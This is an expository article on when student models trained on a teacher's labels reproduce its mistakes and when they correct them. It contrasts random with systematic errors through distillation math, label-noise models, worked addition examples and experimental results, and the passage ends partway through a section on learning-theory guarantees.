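# Random and systematic teacher errors, and when student models correct them

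## Teacher models, student models and why correction might be expected

In machine learning, a teacher is a model, person or other source whose answers, probabilities or grades are used to train another model, the student. Developers use teachers because correct labels are scarce, while a capable model can produce millions of labels, and because a small student that behaves like a large teacher is cheaper to run. Teachers make mistakes, which enter the training data. Students sometimes reproduce these mistakes and sometimes become more accurate than the teacher, depending largely on whether the mistakes follow a pattern the student can learn.

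Human learners can outdo their teachers too. Singleton and Newport (2004), in *When learners surpass their models*, studied a seven-year-old deaf boy they called Simon. His only source of American Sign Language was his parents, who had both learned it after the age of 15 and signed it inconsistently. Newport (2016), in *Statistical language learning*, reports that the parents used the meaningful parts that make up verbs of motion correctly about 70–75% of the time, while Simon did so almost 90% of the time.

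### How a teacher's outputs become training data

In the simplest case, a teacher sorts photographs into classes. It can give the student a hard label, which is one chosen class per photograph, or a soft label, which is a probability for every class. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) explains that the probabilities of wrong answers carry information about which classes resemble each other. For example, a good classifier gives a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot.

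Hinton and colleagues gave the name "distillation" to training a student on a teacher's outputs, but the practice is older. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) traces it to the 1990s, when Leo Breiman and Nong Shang fitted a single decision tree to the predictions of a collection of trees.

A neural network gets its probabilities from raw scores, one score $z_i$ per class, through a formula known as the softmax:

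$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. For three classes with scores 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities at $T=1$ are about 87%, 12% and 2%. At $T=4$ they flatten to 51%, 31% and 19%, and at $T=0.5$ the top class's probability rises to 98%. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature of both models during distillation so that the small probabilities were large enough to affect training, then returned the student's temperature to 1 afterwards.

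Often the photographs have no labels until a model supplies them. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) defines these pseudo-labels as model outputs that developers assign to unlabelled samples and then use as if they were ordinary labels. In self-training, a model produces pseudo-labels for new inputs, and then either it or its successor trains on them. Self-distillation, a slightly different term, means that the teacher and student have the same architecture.

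Some training sets contain both the teacher's labels and labels from elsewhere. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, write the general objective as

$$\xi\,\ell(y_T, y_S) + (1-\xi)\,\ell(y, y_S)$$

where $y_S$ is the student's prediction, $y_T$ the teacher's, $y$ the label that came with the data, and $\ell$ a penalty for disagreement. The weight $\xi$ sets how far the student imitates the teacher. At $\xi = 1$ the teacher is the only authority, and nothing in the new training data contradicts it when it errs.

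Language models fit the same scheme, except that they answer in sequences. A language model writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) calls a token sampled from the teacher a hard label and the teacher's full next-token distribution a soft label. Text from a teacher is thus a sequence of hard labels, and it is all that a developer can get when the teacher's interface returns only text. Even developers with full access often keep only the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens at each position to save storage or computation, as *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes.

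The teacher does not have to write the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the kind of signal (token scores, whole sequences, or a single number used as a grade) from who produces the sequences. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

### What the training rewards

Most of these methods minimise cross-entropy. For a single hard label, this is a penalty of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the student gave to that label. The penalty is small if the student gave the label 90% and large if it gave it 1%, whether or not the label is true.

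Suppose that on a certain kind of photograph the teacher writes the correct label 70% of the time and one particular wrong label otherwise. If the student gives the correct label probability $q$, its average penalty is

$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q = 0.7$, where the penalty is 0.61 using natural logarithms. A student that moved closer to the truth would have a higher penalty, 0.76 if it gave the correct label a probability of 90% and 1.39 at 99%. Training therefore pushes the student back towards the teacher's own frequencies, including its mistakes.

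Training on soft labels, which means matching the teacher's whole distribution, does not change this. Wang and colleagues note that it has the same ideal target as training on sampled tokens, under the usual measure of mismatch. The two methods can still produce different students when data are finite or the student is small.

However, the student's error rate also depends on how answers are chosen from the probabilities it has learned. A student that has learned a 70/30 split can sample, which means drawing an answer at random with those probabilities. It will then be wrong 30% of the time, like its teacher. If its user always takes the most probable answer instead, it is never wrong on this kind of photograph. Lowering the temperature from 1 towards 0 gradually turns sampling into taking the most probable answer.

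Psychologists have observed the same contrast in people. In experiments that Newport describes, adults and children learned a nonsense language in which nouns were followed by *ka* 67% of the time and *po* 33% of the time, with nothing to predict which. Adults reproduced the proportions almost exactly, while children aged five and six said *ka* about 90% of the time. *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (Hudson Kam and Newport, 2009) uses an older experiment, on guessing which of two lights will flash, to show that matching the proportions lowers accuracy. If one light flashes 70% of the time at random, a person who guesses it on 70% of trials is right only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), while a person who always guesses it is right 70% of the time.

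Some learning rules sharpen the proportions in their input by themselves. *When Learners Surpass Their Models* (Mandelshtam and Komarova, 2014), a mathematical study, describes a learner with a counter that runs from 0 to some maximum, say 10. The counter goes up a step each time the learner meets form A and down a step each time it meets form B, stopping at the ends. The learner uses A with a probability equal to the counter's value divided by 10. If its source uses A 70% of the time, the learner ends up using A about 92.5% of the time, according to the paper's formula. The ideal solution under cross-entropy has no such boost, so if a student that fits its teacher perfectly is to improve on it, the sharpening has to happen when an answer is chosen from the student's probabilities.

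### The puzzle and the averaging argument

There are reasons to expect a student model to be no better than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a strong model could simply learn to imitate a weak supervisor, including its errors, because it is trained to match the supervisor's labels. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this in *Transcendence*. In their setup, each input is labelled by an expert picked at random from a group, and a model matches the resulting distribution of answers perfectly. If the model then samples its answers from that distribution, its average score is the average of the experts' scores, so it cannot beat the best expert. With a single teacher, the model's average score equals the teacher's.

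Yet students do sometimes surpass their teachers. This is a stronger result than beating an identical student trained on the original data, which distillation papers also often report. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Who Said What* that the quality of the labels does not cap the quality of the student, "provided the teacher's errors are random". The reasoning behind that condition is the averaging argument, which needs four premises.

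1. On inputs the student treats alike, the correct answer is the teacher's most common one.
2. The student cannot predict from the input when the teacher errs.
3. The student pools similar cases instead of memorising each one.
4. The student's user takes its most probable answer.

A teacher might label 1,000 photographs of cars as "car" 700 times, "truck" 200 times and "van" 100 times. If nothing in a photograph indicates which label it received, the student's best prediction for every photograph is 70% car, 20% truck and 10% van. Its top answer is then "car" for all 1,000, which corrects the teacher's 300 errors even though the student saw only the teacher's labels.

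Without the fourth premise the improvement disappears, because a student that samples from the 70/20/10 distribution is again wrong 30% of the time. The third premise matters because a student with enough capacity can memorize each photograph's label and reproduce all 300 mistakes on the photographs it has seen.

The second premise is less separate from the first than the list suggests. If all 300 mislabelled photographs were taken at night, and the student can tell night from day, it will learn that cars at night are trucks. The daytime photographs are always labelled "car", but "truck" is the most common label among the night ones. If the teacher instead errs on 20% of daytime photographs and 45% of night ones, the student can partly predict the errors, which breaks the second premise as worded. It still answers "car" throughout, because "car" is the most common label in both groups. The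 second premise is therefore slightly stronger than the argument needs. Predictable errors make the student's top answer wrong when they make a wrong label the most common one within a group of inputs the student can recognise.

Simon's signing shows why the first premise matters. For vehicles, his parents most often used a handshape that is wrong in American Sign Language, his father 67% of the time and his mother 47%. Mandelshtam and Komarova report that Simon used it 73% of the time, so his signing for vehicles was more regular than his parents' but less correct. Hudson Kam and Newport take this as good evidence that he was regularising his parents' signing and had no other source for the language.

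Simon's parents got the sign for a plane right only 44% and 11% of the time, but Simon reached 67%. Mandelshtam and Komarova's explanation is that a correct form can be the most common one even when it makes up well under half the total, as long as the errors are split among several alternatives. This account doesn't fit children perfectly, since Newport notes that they sometimes make up their own rules and don't always favour the most frequent form.

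When the answers are numbers instead of classes, errors can cancel without any vote. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives an exact result for a simple case. The true answer is a weighted sum of $d$ features. The teacher uses slightly wrong weights, off by a fixed amount $\delta$, and adds random noise of variance $\tau^2$ to each answer. A student that fits the teacher's answers to $n$ examples by least squares has an expected error, beyond what is unavoidable, of

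$$\delta^{\top}\Sigma\,\delta + \frac{\tau^2 d}{n-d-1}$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary together. With ten features and noise of variance 1, the second term is 0.1 at 111 examples and 0.01 at 1,011, and it keeps falling. The first term does not contain $n$ at all. More data from the same teacher will never remove it.

By the same formula, a teacher that is less noisy than real outcomes can be a better source of training data when examples are few. If the teacher's wrong weights add 0.01 to the student's error and its noise variance is 0.5 lower than that of the outcomes, its advantage in the ten-feature case ends at 511 examples. With more examples than that, the student would do better to learn from the real outcomes.

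### Correction through what the student brings

Averaging cannot remove an error that the teacher makes every time, but a student may still avoid the error if it learned the right answer in earlier training. Burns and colleagues hope for this. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some knowledge of whether the code does what the user asked, so a weak teacher's labels need only indicate the task to draw that knowledge out.

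Suppose a teacher model labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and always labels sarcastic ones as favourable. A student model already trained on a lot of text may be able to tell praise from criticism, even when the criticism is sarcastic. Because that distinction fits most of the teacher's labels, the student may learn to apply it before it learns the teacher's error. But with enough sarcastic examples and enough training, the student can learn the error too, since training penalises it for departing from the teacher's labels.

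A student can also fail to learn a teacher's error because it cannot represent the pattern behind it. Suppose a teacher labels red cars as fire engines, but the student sees only black-and-white pictures. The student cannot distinguish red cars from other cars, so the wrong labels are effectively random noise. The averaging argument then applies as before, provided that "car" is still the most common label for these pictures. Whether an error is systematic or random can therefore depend on what the student can represent.

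Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general form of this for students that are linear in the labels they receive, under squared error. A teacher's worth depends on its errors after the student's learning method has transformed them. The raw errors can be badly misleading, and weighting several teachers by them can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting. Unlabelled data alone is not enough to determine a teacher's worth to a given student, but the missing information is limited and some correct labels can supply it.

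A student model's difficulty in imitating its teacher's errors may be a temporary advantage. Burns and colleagues warn that their strong models may have lacked the features needed to imitate a weak model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably have detailed representations of how people behave. Such a student would be able to copy human teachers' errors much more easily.

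## What makes an error random or systematic

Metrology, the science of measurement, separates random and systematic errors by how they behave when a measurement is repeated. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's official vocabulary, defines systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably, and random error as the component that varies unpredictably. The two add up to the total error. A scale that always reads 2 kg too high has a systematic error, and so does a scale whose reading drifts predictably with room temperature.

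Applying this to a teacher model means deciding what counts as a repetition and who has to do the predicting. A student learns from many similar inputs, so the repetition that matters is the next similar input, and the student does the predicting. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the correct label, $\tilde{y}$ for the teacher's label and $\phi(x)$ for everything the student can work out from the input. The chance of a teacher error, given what the student can work out, is

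$$e(x) = P(\tilde{y} \neq y \mid \phi(x))$$

The errors are random for that student if $e(x)$ is the same for every input, and fully systematic if $e(x)$ is either 0 or 1 for each input. Many real errors fall in between. The student can learn systematic errors without recognising them as errors, since it only has to learn what the teacher will write.

Some authors define random and systematic errors differently. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) calls an error systematic if it comes from ambiguity in the task and random if it comes from the annotator. By that definition, a badly tuned model that mislabels every sarcastic review makes random errors, even though a student model could copy them perfectly.

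### Three teachers of addition

Suppose a student learns two-digit addition from a teacher's answers, and the units digits of both numbers are random. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 add up to 10 or more, so 45% of problems need a carry.

Teachers A and B both answer 55% of addition problems correctly. Teacher A makes errors on random problems, and its wrong answers are scattered, so it might answer 27 + 35 with 19, 88 or 143. Teacher B never carries, so it answers 52 instead of 62, and it gets only the problems that require a carry wrong, but it gets all of those wrong.

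Teacher A's student can learn addition, because one rule produces all of A's right answers and no rule produces the wrong ones. The student's most probable answer can therefore become the correct sum. The student doesn't have to see any problem twice, because the same rule applies to every problem. Teacher B's student can learn a rule too, but the rule that fits all of B's answers is addition without carrying. In the formula, $e(x)$ is 0.45 on every problem for teacher A, and either 0 or 1 for teacher B.

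Teacher C adds correctly except that it sometimes drops a carry, at random. An ideal student learns the teacher's frequencies and always gives its most probable answer. If the teacher drops 40% of carries, the correct sum is still its more common answer on problems that need a carry, so the student gets every problem right. If the teacher drops 60%, the wrong sum is more common, so the student drops every carry. The table gives the ideal student's scores.

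| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| A: scattered errors on 45% of problems | 55% | 100% |
| B: never carries | 55% | 55% |
| C: drops 40% of carries | 82% | 100% |
| C: drops 60% of carries | 73% | 55% |

A teacher that drops 60% of carries is more accurate than teacher A, but its student is much less accurate than teacher A's student and less accurate than the teacher. The threshold is 50% here because there is only one wrong alternative to the right answer.

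### What an error varies over

An error can vary between repeated answers to one question, between questions, between teachers or between training runs. It can be random in one of these ways and fixed in another. Teacher A is like a printed table of sums in which someone has replaced 45% of the entries with random numbers. If the entry for 27 + 35 is wrong, looking it up again gives the same wrong answer, so repeating the question doesn't reveal the error. But the errors follow no pattern from one problem to the next, and a student can still learn addition from the table.

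Research on language models often looks at repeated answers to the same question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word "confabulations" for wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. The paper distinguishes confabulations from errors a model makes consistently because its training data contained a common misconception.

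*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) separates systematic from random error by sampling a fixed model, usually at least 30 times per question. It splits the model's error into bias, the error of its average behaviour, and variance, the scatter around that average. For example, two models might each score 70% on yes-or-no questions, the first by being right 70% of the time on every question and the second by always being right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Under squared error, variance makes up 70% of the first model's error and none of the second's.

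An ideal student of the wavering model would get every question right, because the correct answer is always the more common one. The split into bias and variance doesn't determine what a student of the unwavering model would learn, because that model's fixed mistakes could be scattered across unrelated questions, like the misprints in the table of sums, or they could share a pattern that the student can learn.

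On short factual questions, mistakes that a model repeats across samples seem to make up a larger share of errors in larger models. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's top answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. In the Qwen and Llama families, other errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. On hard questions, by contrast, Hägele and colleagues found that variance tended to account for a larger share of error in bigger models, though the trend was noisy.

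Answers can also vary for reasons other than error. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out that a perfectly coherent model may give conflicting answers if a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both causes and sampled each one 20 times. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models they tested averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question. They also report that the trend with model size in Hägele and colleagues' own data reverses under most conventional consistency measures.

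Changing a prompt can also change a model's answers. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, varied the structure of prompts, for example by shuffling the answer options. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, models changed their answers to more than half the questions while their accuracy barely moved. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy was similar but the errors were mostly the same under every prompt. A developer who labels a dataset with one fixed prompt doesn't see this variation, and the training data contain only one of the answers the model might have given to each question.

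Different teachers may or may not share errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. These errors recur across one teacher's samples but mostly differ between teachers. On multiple-choice questions, however, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance, and that more accurate models agreed more. The two figures are compatible because Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong, and a multiple-choice question has few wrong options.

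Unrelated models can choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting. To account for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options were. Across 38 models, pairs still shared wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were independent.

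Adding teachers helps less when they share the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

The same problem arises in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026), which describes building a database of material properties by extracting numbers from scientific papers. A single misread digit stands out against independent reports of the same quantity, but if the software misreads a unit convention in every paper that uses it, the wrong values can outnumber the correct ones, and then no purely statistical check can find the error.

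Finally, errors can vary between training runs. Hägele and colleagues note that the classical analysis of bias and variance retrains a model with different random seeds or data, whereas they keep one model fixed. The classical analysis counts a mistake that only one run in ten would produce as variance. But if the model from that run becomes the teacher, the mistake can appear in every relevant label, and the student gets no labels from the runs that would have avoided it.

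### Three models of label noise

Researchers usually describe label noise by the probability that one label turns into another. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, collects these probabilities in a transition matrix:

$$T_{ij} = P(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i)$$

In uniform noise, also known as symmetric noise, every wrong label is equally likely. With $K$ classes and an error rate of $\varepsilon$,

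$$T_{ii} = 1-\varepsilon, \qquad T_{ij} = \frac{\varepsilon}{K-1} \quad (i \neq j)$$

With ten classes and an error rate of 45%, each wrong label appears 5% of the time. Teacher A's scattered sums resemble this case.

In class-dependent noise, some confusions are more common than others. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) gives the example of annotators who label trucks as automobiles because the images have low resolution. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) describes how concentrated such noise is by its spread, the number of different wrong labels that examples of a class can receive. With a spread of 1, all the errors for a class have the same wrong label.

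In input-dependent noise, the probabilities can differ for every input:

$$T_{ij}(x) = P(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i, x)$$

Teacher B shows why this can matter. B's errors depend on the units digits, but a class-dependent matrix uses only the correct answer. If every pair of two-digit numbers is equally common, 43 ordered pairs add up to 62, and 28 of them need a carry, so the matrix can record only that 62 turns into 52 in 65% of cases. It would therefore predict that B often answers 52 to 21 + 41, which B never does because that sum needs no carry.

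*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes input-dependent noise as a better fit for real annotation errors, and generates it from a model's predictions and uncertainty. However, the general formula fits any teacher, even one that always gives the same label to the same input, in which case every entry of $T(x)$ is 0 or 1. A useful model therefore has to specify how the errors depend on the input.

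For the mistakes of teacher models, two related papers use the teacher's confidence. Iliopoulos, Kontonis and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples*, observe that a teacher's noise is "neither random nor adversarial" and that its accuracy rises with the gap between its two highest class probabilities. They assign each input a probability $p(x)$ that the teacher's label is wrong, estimated from a small set of examples with true labels. Each training example then gets the weight

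$$w(x) = \frac{1}{1 + p(x)\,(D(x) - 1)}$$

where $D(x)$ is the student's penalty under the teacher's label divided by its penalty under the true label. If $p(x)$ is 40% and the wrong label makes the penalty five times larger, the weight is 0.38.

*SLaM* (Kontonis, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2023) adds an assumption about which wrong label the teacher gives. It assumes that the teacher is right with probability $\alpha(x)$, and that otherwise its answer is a random wrong class from its $k(x)$ most probable classes, which also include the correct one. This suits large label sets, where the teacher's top few classes are informative even when its first choice is wrong. In one of the paper's experiments, an image classifier trained on a tenth of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, ranked the correct class first 53% of the time and in its top ten 84% of the time.

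The training method adds the estimated noise to the student's prediction before comparing it with the teacher's label. Suppose $\alpha(x)$ is 70% and $k(x)$ is 2. If the student is certain of the right answer, the method converts its prediction to a 70/30 split, which matches how often the teacher gives each label. The student's penalty is therefore lowest when it is certain of the right answer, whereas ordinary training would push the student's own prediction towards 70/30.

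The correction helped most when the teacher was poor. With true labels for 5% of ImageNet, the teacher scored 39.5%, an ordinary student 41.7% and a student trained with the correction 48.1%. With 30%, both students scored 69.1%. The results suggest that confidence captures a useful part of a teacher's noise, but they do not show that the rest is random. A teacher that always confused the same two classes would violate the assumption that wrong labels are drawn evenly from the top few classes.

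### The same error for different students

The student whose images of red cars were black and white could not predict its teacher's error, because its $\phi(x)$ did not include colour. A student may also be unable to find the pattern even when its input contains all the information it needs.

The extreme case comes from cryptography, where a pseudorandom generator turns a short secret seed into a long string of digits by a fixed procedure. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the string exactly, but without it no reasonably fast program can tell the string from coin flips, assuming certain widely believed but unproven conjectures hold. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) concludes that "randomness may be in the eye of the beholder".

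*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of information on this idea. It divides the content of a dataset into structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn and a remainder that looks random to that observer. The division changes with the amount of computing power the observer has.

Suppose Teacher C drops 40% of carries by a fixed rule instead of at random, omitting the carry whenever the first number ends in 1, 8 or 9. These endings cover exactly 40% of the problems that need a carry. A student that can add can probably learn this rule too. If it does, it will reproduce every mistake and score 82%, like its teacher. If a pseudorandom string selects 40% of the carry problems instead, the teacher is just as deterministic and just as accurate. But to a student without the seed, carries appear to be dropped at random 40% of the time,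 so its most probable answer is always the correct sum unless it memorises individual problems.

Between these extremes, whether a student learns a trigger depends on the student's size and earlier training, the number of examples and the length of training. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, varied how easily models could learn which wrong answer would appear in arithmetic text. Models assigned a smaller share of probability to correct answers when the choice of wrong answer followed a learnable rule.

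A developer therefore cannot classify a teacher's errors by inspecting the teacher alone. A more direct test is to train a model similar to the student to predict where the teacher errs, using examples with true labels. If the model succeeds, that suggests the student can learn the errors too. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that the student cannot, since a larger student or one trained on more examples might still learn the pattern. A weaker student is not always safer, because one that cannot learn the errors may also be unable to learn the task.

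### Consistent errors and confident errors

A teacher's error is consistent if the teacher repeats it, and confident if the teacher gives it a high probability. The two are closely connected when the samples come from a fixed prompt. If a model gives a wrong answer 90% probability, the chance that 15 samples all give that answer is $0.9^{15}$, or 21%. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely answers even more likely. If only one other answer is possible, the chance of 15 identical wrong answers then rises to 83%. Their test for self-consistent errors can therefore include errors in which the model's confidence is noticeably below 100%.

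A model can be confident in each answer but inconsistent across prompts when something other than the random seed changes. For example, it might give one wrong option 95% probability, then give a different option 95% after someone shuffles the list.

A teacher can also be consistent without being confident. Suppose it gives every sarcastic, unfavourable film review a 55% chance of being favourable and a 45% chance of being unfavourable. If the developer keeps only the teacher's top answer, every label is wrong. If the developer samples the labels, 55% are wrong, and soft labels preserve the 55/45 split. An ideal student's most probable answer is wrong in all three cases. But sampled and soft labels, unlike top-answer labels, still contain evidence for the correct answer, so a modest amount of better data could make it the student's most probable answer.

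Errors that are both consistent and confident are hard to find from the teacher's own outputs. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies between samples. They scored it by how often it was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. For Llama3.1-8B on science questions, it scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models can make high-certainty errors even on questions they can otherwise answer correctly, and that some of these errors recur across different settings.

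Training methods that rely on confident labels also miss such errors. If 98% of a teacher's most confident labels are correct, $p(x)$ is 2% for all of them, including the wrong ones. With the same fivefold penalty as before, Iliopoulos and colleagues' formula gives a wrong label in that group a weight of 0.93, so the student trains on it almost as if it were correct.

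## How often the teacher must be right

The first premise of the averaging argument is that the teacher's most common answer is the correct one on inputs the student treats alike. With ten possible answers, a teacher can meet this requirement while being wrong almost 90% of the time, if it spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other nine.

### The margin condition

Take a group of inputs that the student treats alike, and let $p_k$ be the share of them with label $k$. If the student gives label $k$ the probability $q_k$, its average penalty under cross-entropy is

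$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k \;=\; -\sum_k p_k \log p_k \;+\; \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on the student. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when $q_k = p_k$ for every label. The ideal student therefore reproduces the label frequencies exactly, and its most probable answer is the most frequent label. If $y$ is the correct label, that answer is right exactly when the margin is positive:

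$$m = p_y - \max_{k \neq y} p_k > 0$$

How often the teacher must be right depends on how its errors are distributed among the wrong labels. If all its errors are the same wrong label, the teacher must be right more than half the time. If it spreads them evenly over $K-1$ wrong labels, it only has to be right slightly more than $1/K$ of the time.

Real students' probabilities follow the label frequencies to some extent. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained Laya, a model that reads a short text and chooses among named options, on 2,818 examples written by a language model. They then replaced some of the labels with random wrong ones. The student's average confidence in its top answer was 93% with the original labels, and 82%, 71% and 54% with 10%, 20% and 40% of them replaced. Its accuracy fell much less, from 86.9% with the original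 labels to 78.1% with 40% replaced. Some of the drop in confidence may have come from the training software, which also adjusted the student's temperature using data with the same share of wrong labels.

### Experiments with mostly random labels

Suppose a dataset contains $\alpha$ random labels for every clean one, and each random label is equally likely to be any of the $K$ classes. A random label is then correct by chance $1/K$ of the time. The correct label's frequency, each wrong label's frequency and the margin are

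$$p_y = \frac{1+\alpha/K}{1+\alpha}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha/K}{1+\alpha}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}$$

With 10 classes and 100 random labels for each clean one, every 101 labels for similar images include, on average, 11 correct labels and 10 of each of the nine wrong labels. The correct label therefore leads each wrong one by 1/101 of the labels.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained image classifiers on mixtures of this kind. Earlier experiments had usually replaced correct labels with wrong ones, which also reduces the number of correct examples. Rolnick and colleagues kept the clean examples and added noisy ones, then tested the networks on images with true labels. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet, where they counted an answer as correct if the true class was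 among the network's top five guesses.

| Dataset | Classes | Random labels per clean one | Correct label's frequency | Each wrong label's frequency | Best network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% (top five) |

The results depended heavily on the type of network. On the noisiest MNIST mixture, a network with a single layer scored about 40%, while a convolutional network, a type designed for images, scored 91%.

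In these experiments, the noisy examples were copies of the clean images, so a network saw the same picture many times with conflicting labels. A teacher usually labels each input only once, which could make it harder for a student to average out the errors. Rolnick and colleagues tested this by keeping 2,500 clean MNIST images and putting the random labels on other MNIST images. The results were almost identical, so the network was evidently pooling labels across different pictures of the same digit.

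Random labels did less damage on irrelevant images. When the noisy examples in the CIFAR-10 experiment came from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, accuracy dropped about half as much. Images of pure static did no noticeable harm. This fits the margin condition, which concerns only the labels on inputs that the student treats alike.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested uneven noise, using MNIST with 20 noisy labels per clean one. With even noise, the correct label has a frequency of 14.3% and each wrong label 9.5%. They gradually made one wrong label more common until it was as frequent as the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until the two frequencies were nearly equal. The results were similar whether or not the favoured wrong label was one that networks easily confuse with the correct digit.

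### The cost in data

A small margin is hard to detect in a small sample. If a student sees 1,000 labels for similar digits from the noisiest MNIST mixture, the correct label will appear about 109 times on average and each wrong label 99 times, a lead of 10. But the lead over any one wrong label typically varies by about 14 either way, so a wrong label will often appear most often. With 100,000 labels, the expected lead is 990 and the typical variation is only about 144.

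The correct answer's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of labels, while the random variation in that lead grows with the square root of the number of labels. The number of labels needed to identify the correct answer is therefore roughly proportional to one over the margin squared, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the labels needed.

To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues' convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The totals are about 22,000 and 510,000 examples, a ratio of about 23. The margins are 1/11 and 1/51, so the ratio should be $(51/11)^2 \approx 21.5$ under the inverse-square rule. Rolnick and colleagues do not make this rough calculation, and two data points cannot establish the rule. They report that the number of clean labels needed rises slightly faster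 than in proportion to $\alpha$, the number of random labels per clean one, which is close to what the rule implies.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove a bound with the same dependence. For each input, they compare the lead of the most common noisy label over each alternative with the lead that the same label has under the true probabilities. The smallest ratio is the input's "relative signal strength", which is equal to the margin when the true label is certain and positive. Suppose this strength is above $\kappa$ on all inputs except a share $r$. A student that makes as few errors as possible on its noisy training labels then has an expected error rate, beyond the best achievable, of at most about

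$$r + \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $V$ measures how flexible the student is, and the formula omits constants and logarithmic factors. If $\kappa$ halves, $n$ must be four times larger to keep the second term the same. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that uses only the noisy labels can do much better.

Training updates a network on one small batch of examples at a time, with 128 examples per batch in most of Rolnick and colleagues' experiments. They suggest that the effects of random labels mostly cancel within a batch, while those of correct labels add up. Larger batches did make their networks more robust. When they simulated an infinitely large batch by adding the average effect of the noise directly to the penalty, accuracy on MNIST did not fall as $\alpha$ increased.

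### Guarantees from learning theory

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) analysed a learner whose yes-or-no labels are each flipped with a fixed probability. For k-CNF formulas, a class of logical rules, they gave an efficient learning algorithm that works whenever the flip rate is below one half.

Gábor Lugosi's *Learning with an unreliable teacher* (1992) proved related results for two classes, and Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, extended one of them to any number of classes. Suppose the true probability of label $k$ for some input is $\pi_k$, and the teacher errs at a rate $\varepsilon$, with every wrong label equally likely. The frequency of label $k$ in the teacher's answers is then

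$$p_k = \frac{\varepsilon}{K-1} + \left(1 - \frac{K\varepsilon}{K-1}\right)\pi_k$$

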